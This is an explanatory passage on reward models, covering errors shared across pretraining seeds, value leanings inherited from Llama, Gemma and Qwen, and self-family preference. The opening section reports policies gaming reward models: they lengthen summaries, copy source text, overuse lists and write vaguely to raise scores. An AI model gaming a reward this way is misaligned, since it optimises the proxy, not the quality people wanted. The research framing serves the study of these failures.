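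### Errors common to every pretraining run

Reward models from all five pretraining runs shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with 770-million-parameter reward models, the summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. People had only slightly favoured longer summaries and copying in the preference data. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The ensembles rewarded these changes, as their individual models did.

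Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data, so the labels gave no direct reason to favour them. Yet after reinforcement learning with any of three of the five reward models, or with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. The reward models may have inherited a bias towards lists from their common pretraining corpus. They may also have learned from the labels to reward something that tends to go with lists, such as an orderly tone. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it varied only the seed and kept the corpus and labels the same.

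Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a more general reason why ensembles fail here. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those responses.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model's values could also depend on which model family it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* using exhaustive token search. They ask a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then rank the tokens by score. Because the method scores every token instead of sampling, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

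They used word lists from psychology to turn the rankings into a measure of values. One covers agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The other covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For the main comparison, they scored only the listed words and took the median rank of each group.

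One study compared ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The reversal is important because a reward model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would also rank it highly as the worst thing.

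The differences were about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a result drawn at random from the group with the stronger preference would exceed one from the other group about 61 per cent of the time, so the two groups overlap a lot. The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

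The results for the moral themes are less clear. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. These three differences look more like differences in how the models score certain words in general than in values.

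Token search has other limits. It tests one-word answers, which people rarely compare, so its inputs are far from most preference data. Inherited leanings should be strongest on such inputs and may matter much less in a long answer about tax law. The method also finds odd answers. After training, one of the five highest-scoring tokens for a Qwen-based reward model was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "merchantability", which is common in software licences. Because model families divide text into tokens differently, a direct comparison of two families can only use tokens they share.

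Christian and colleagues reply that their results hold across many wordings of the question. They also cite their earlier 2025 study, which found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens, using a search technique from jailbreak research. This gives some reassurance, but nine tokens is still very short. The evidence also concerns only the scores, and it has not yet been shown how far a policy trained on them would adopt the same leanings.

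### The same leanings in the pretrained models

The ten reward models differ in size and preference data as well as in family. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves.

One test measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same difference as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. So did the versions that had only been pretrained. The difference therefore existed before instruction tuning.

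They also compared the models over their whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, log(q / p) shows how strongly Llama favours it. As in the implicit rewards of DPO, this difference can be read as the reward that would turn one model into the other. The trouble is that the largest ratios belong to tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

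score = ½ (p + q) · log(q / p)

If Gemma gives a token a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.1 and the score is 0.22. If they give a junk token probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸, the logarithm is 9.2, but the score is less than a ten-millionth.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" or "obedience", and compared it with the original. Those ten words were the ten highest-scoring tokens, so the measure can detect a known change in values.

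In a comparison of Gemma with Llama on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. All these pairings used instruction-tuned models and a single question, so the gap may not grow with size for other values or for pretrained models.

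It is unclear which part of pretraining produced the difference, because the companies used different text, filtering methods and architectures, and the study did not vary these one at a time.

### How far preference data override the start

Similar leanings in a language model and a reward model do not prove that one caused the other. To get stronger evidence, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data, loss and settings for both. Any systematic difference between the two reward models must therefore come from the starting checkpoint.

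In training on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, then stayed about the same until training ended. As expected, the two models moved closer together, with the Gemma-based model raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raising its scores for communion words such as "families".

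To vary the number of labels, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. More data reduced the gap, but the source of the data made little difference. They conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to "mitigate" the difference between Llama and Gemma. This figure is rough because each condition had one training run per starting model and the comparison used a single question. The training also used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have removed the gap with less data.

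The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. This time the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained with 106,000 pairs. The number of labels needed to override an inherited leaning evidently depends on the starting model, and may also depend on whether the preference data contain anything relevant. A very large dataset of programming questions, for example, could contain almost nothing about freedom or love.

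The widest gap after heavy training was between two publicly released GRM models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, which still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The GRM method is designed to preserve useful pretrained features, so it could plausibly preserve the pretrained model's leanings too. But the GRM models differ from those Christian and colleagues trained themselves in data and training procedure as well as in the loss. Christian and colleagues present the explanation as a possibility that needs a more targeted experiment.

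Developers may face a trade-off, because the features that make GRM more accurate may be hard to separate from the ones that lead a reward model to favour "love" over "freedom". Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the difference in values, because reward models that differ in this way can score about equally well on RewardBench.

### Text from the same model family

Reward models also inherit a preference for responses written by particular language models. *RewardBench 2* tested this with eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. It had each reward model rank the eight responses to each prompt, then compared the ranks that different groups of reward models gave to the same language model. Using ranks avoids the problem that each reward model scores on its own scale, and comparing ranks for the same language model accounts for some of the eight writing better than others.

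*RewardBench 2* reports that reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's responses slightly higher than the other groups did. The effect was statistically significant and appeared with each of two preference datasets. Training on the Tülu preference data also made reward models favour Tülu's responses more, which is unsurprising because that dataset includes responses written by a Tülu model.

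At least part of this leaning must come from training after pretraining. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained model, yet reward models built on Tülu ranked Tülu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama Instruct did. A likely mechanism is that a reward model gives slightly higher scores to text to which its starting checkpoint assigns high probability, but the experiment did not test this.

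The effect could distort comparisons between reward models. If a benchmark took most of its good responses from Llama, Llama-based reward models would have a small unearned advantage. *RewardBench 2* uses responses from many different models partly for this reason.

It also creates a problem for reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula that motivated POLAR gives the best possible policy for a penalty of strength β:

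π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The initial policy's biases enter the formula through π₀, and the reward model's enter through r. If both models come from the same lineage, as *RewardBench 2* recommends for PPO, they may have the same biases. The paper's PPO experiments used β = 0.05, at which an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7. Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum, but the formula shows how a small bias in the reward can greatly change the policy.

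### Social and political bias

Reward models can also show political bias. Christian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues that found this bias but did not establish its source. It could have come from pretraining, instruction tuning or the people who labelled the data, and each would call for a different remedy. The design used for agency and communion could help identify the source. Researchers would look for the bias in the pretrained model, train reward models from several starting checkpoints on identical data, and see whether the differences persist.

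Psychologists have found that recommendation letters tend to describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. A reward model that favours agentic words over communal ones, or the reverse, might therefore rate typical descriptions of men and women differently. This is speculation, since Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, not descriptions of people.

### Whether random weights would avoid the problem

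A reward model that started from random weights would inherit nothing from Llama or Gemma. It would have no initial leaning towards "love" or "freedom" beyond accidental differences in its scores, and several such models would not share one pretrained network's mistakes. Gleave and Irving point out that most earlier research on uncertainty trained networks from scratch, which avoids the problem of a shared start. Christiano and colleagues, whose reward models started from random weights, found that using an ensemble to choose the comparisons helped in about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. But those tasks are so unlike judging summaries that the different starting weights may not be why it helped.

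The usual reply, which is plausible, is that a reward model trained from scratch would fill the same gaps with cruder cues, such as length or formatting. Christian and colleagues cite research showing that networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns first. A randomly initialised network could learn only simple patterns from a few thousand labels.

None of these studies tests the reply, because every text reward model in them started from pretrained weights. But their results weaken its strongest version. The T5 reward models had plenty of pretraining, and policies still got higher scores from them through length, copying and lists. Pretraining evidently does not stop a reward model from using crude cues, so any advantage over a random start must lie in how heavily the model relies on them.

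Averaging several reward models should partly cancel arbitrary differences in their initial scores, which vary with the seed. It would not remove a bias inherited from a single pretrained model, because every member of the ensemble would have it. It also would not remove a crude cue learned from the labels, because all the members train on the same preferences. An ensemble of reward models trained from scratch might therefore avoid Gemma's values but still give the longest answer the highest score.

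Giving up pretraining would be a drastic way to remove a moderate leaning that more labels can sometimes reduce. Gleave and Irving themselves think fine-tuning needs far fewer labels, and they propose using more varied pretrained models rather than training from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles suggest that this can work, and the team has released all 15 of its pretrained models. Pretraining five large language models just to build a reward model would cost far too much for most developers, but they could combine reward models built on existing families. The result would depend on which families they chose. Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion, so an ensemble of Gemma, Qwen and Llama would probably lean that way too.
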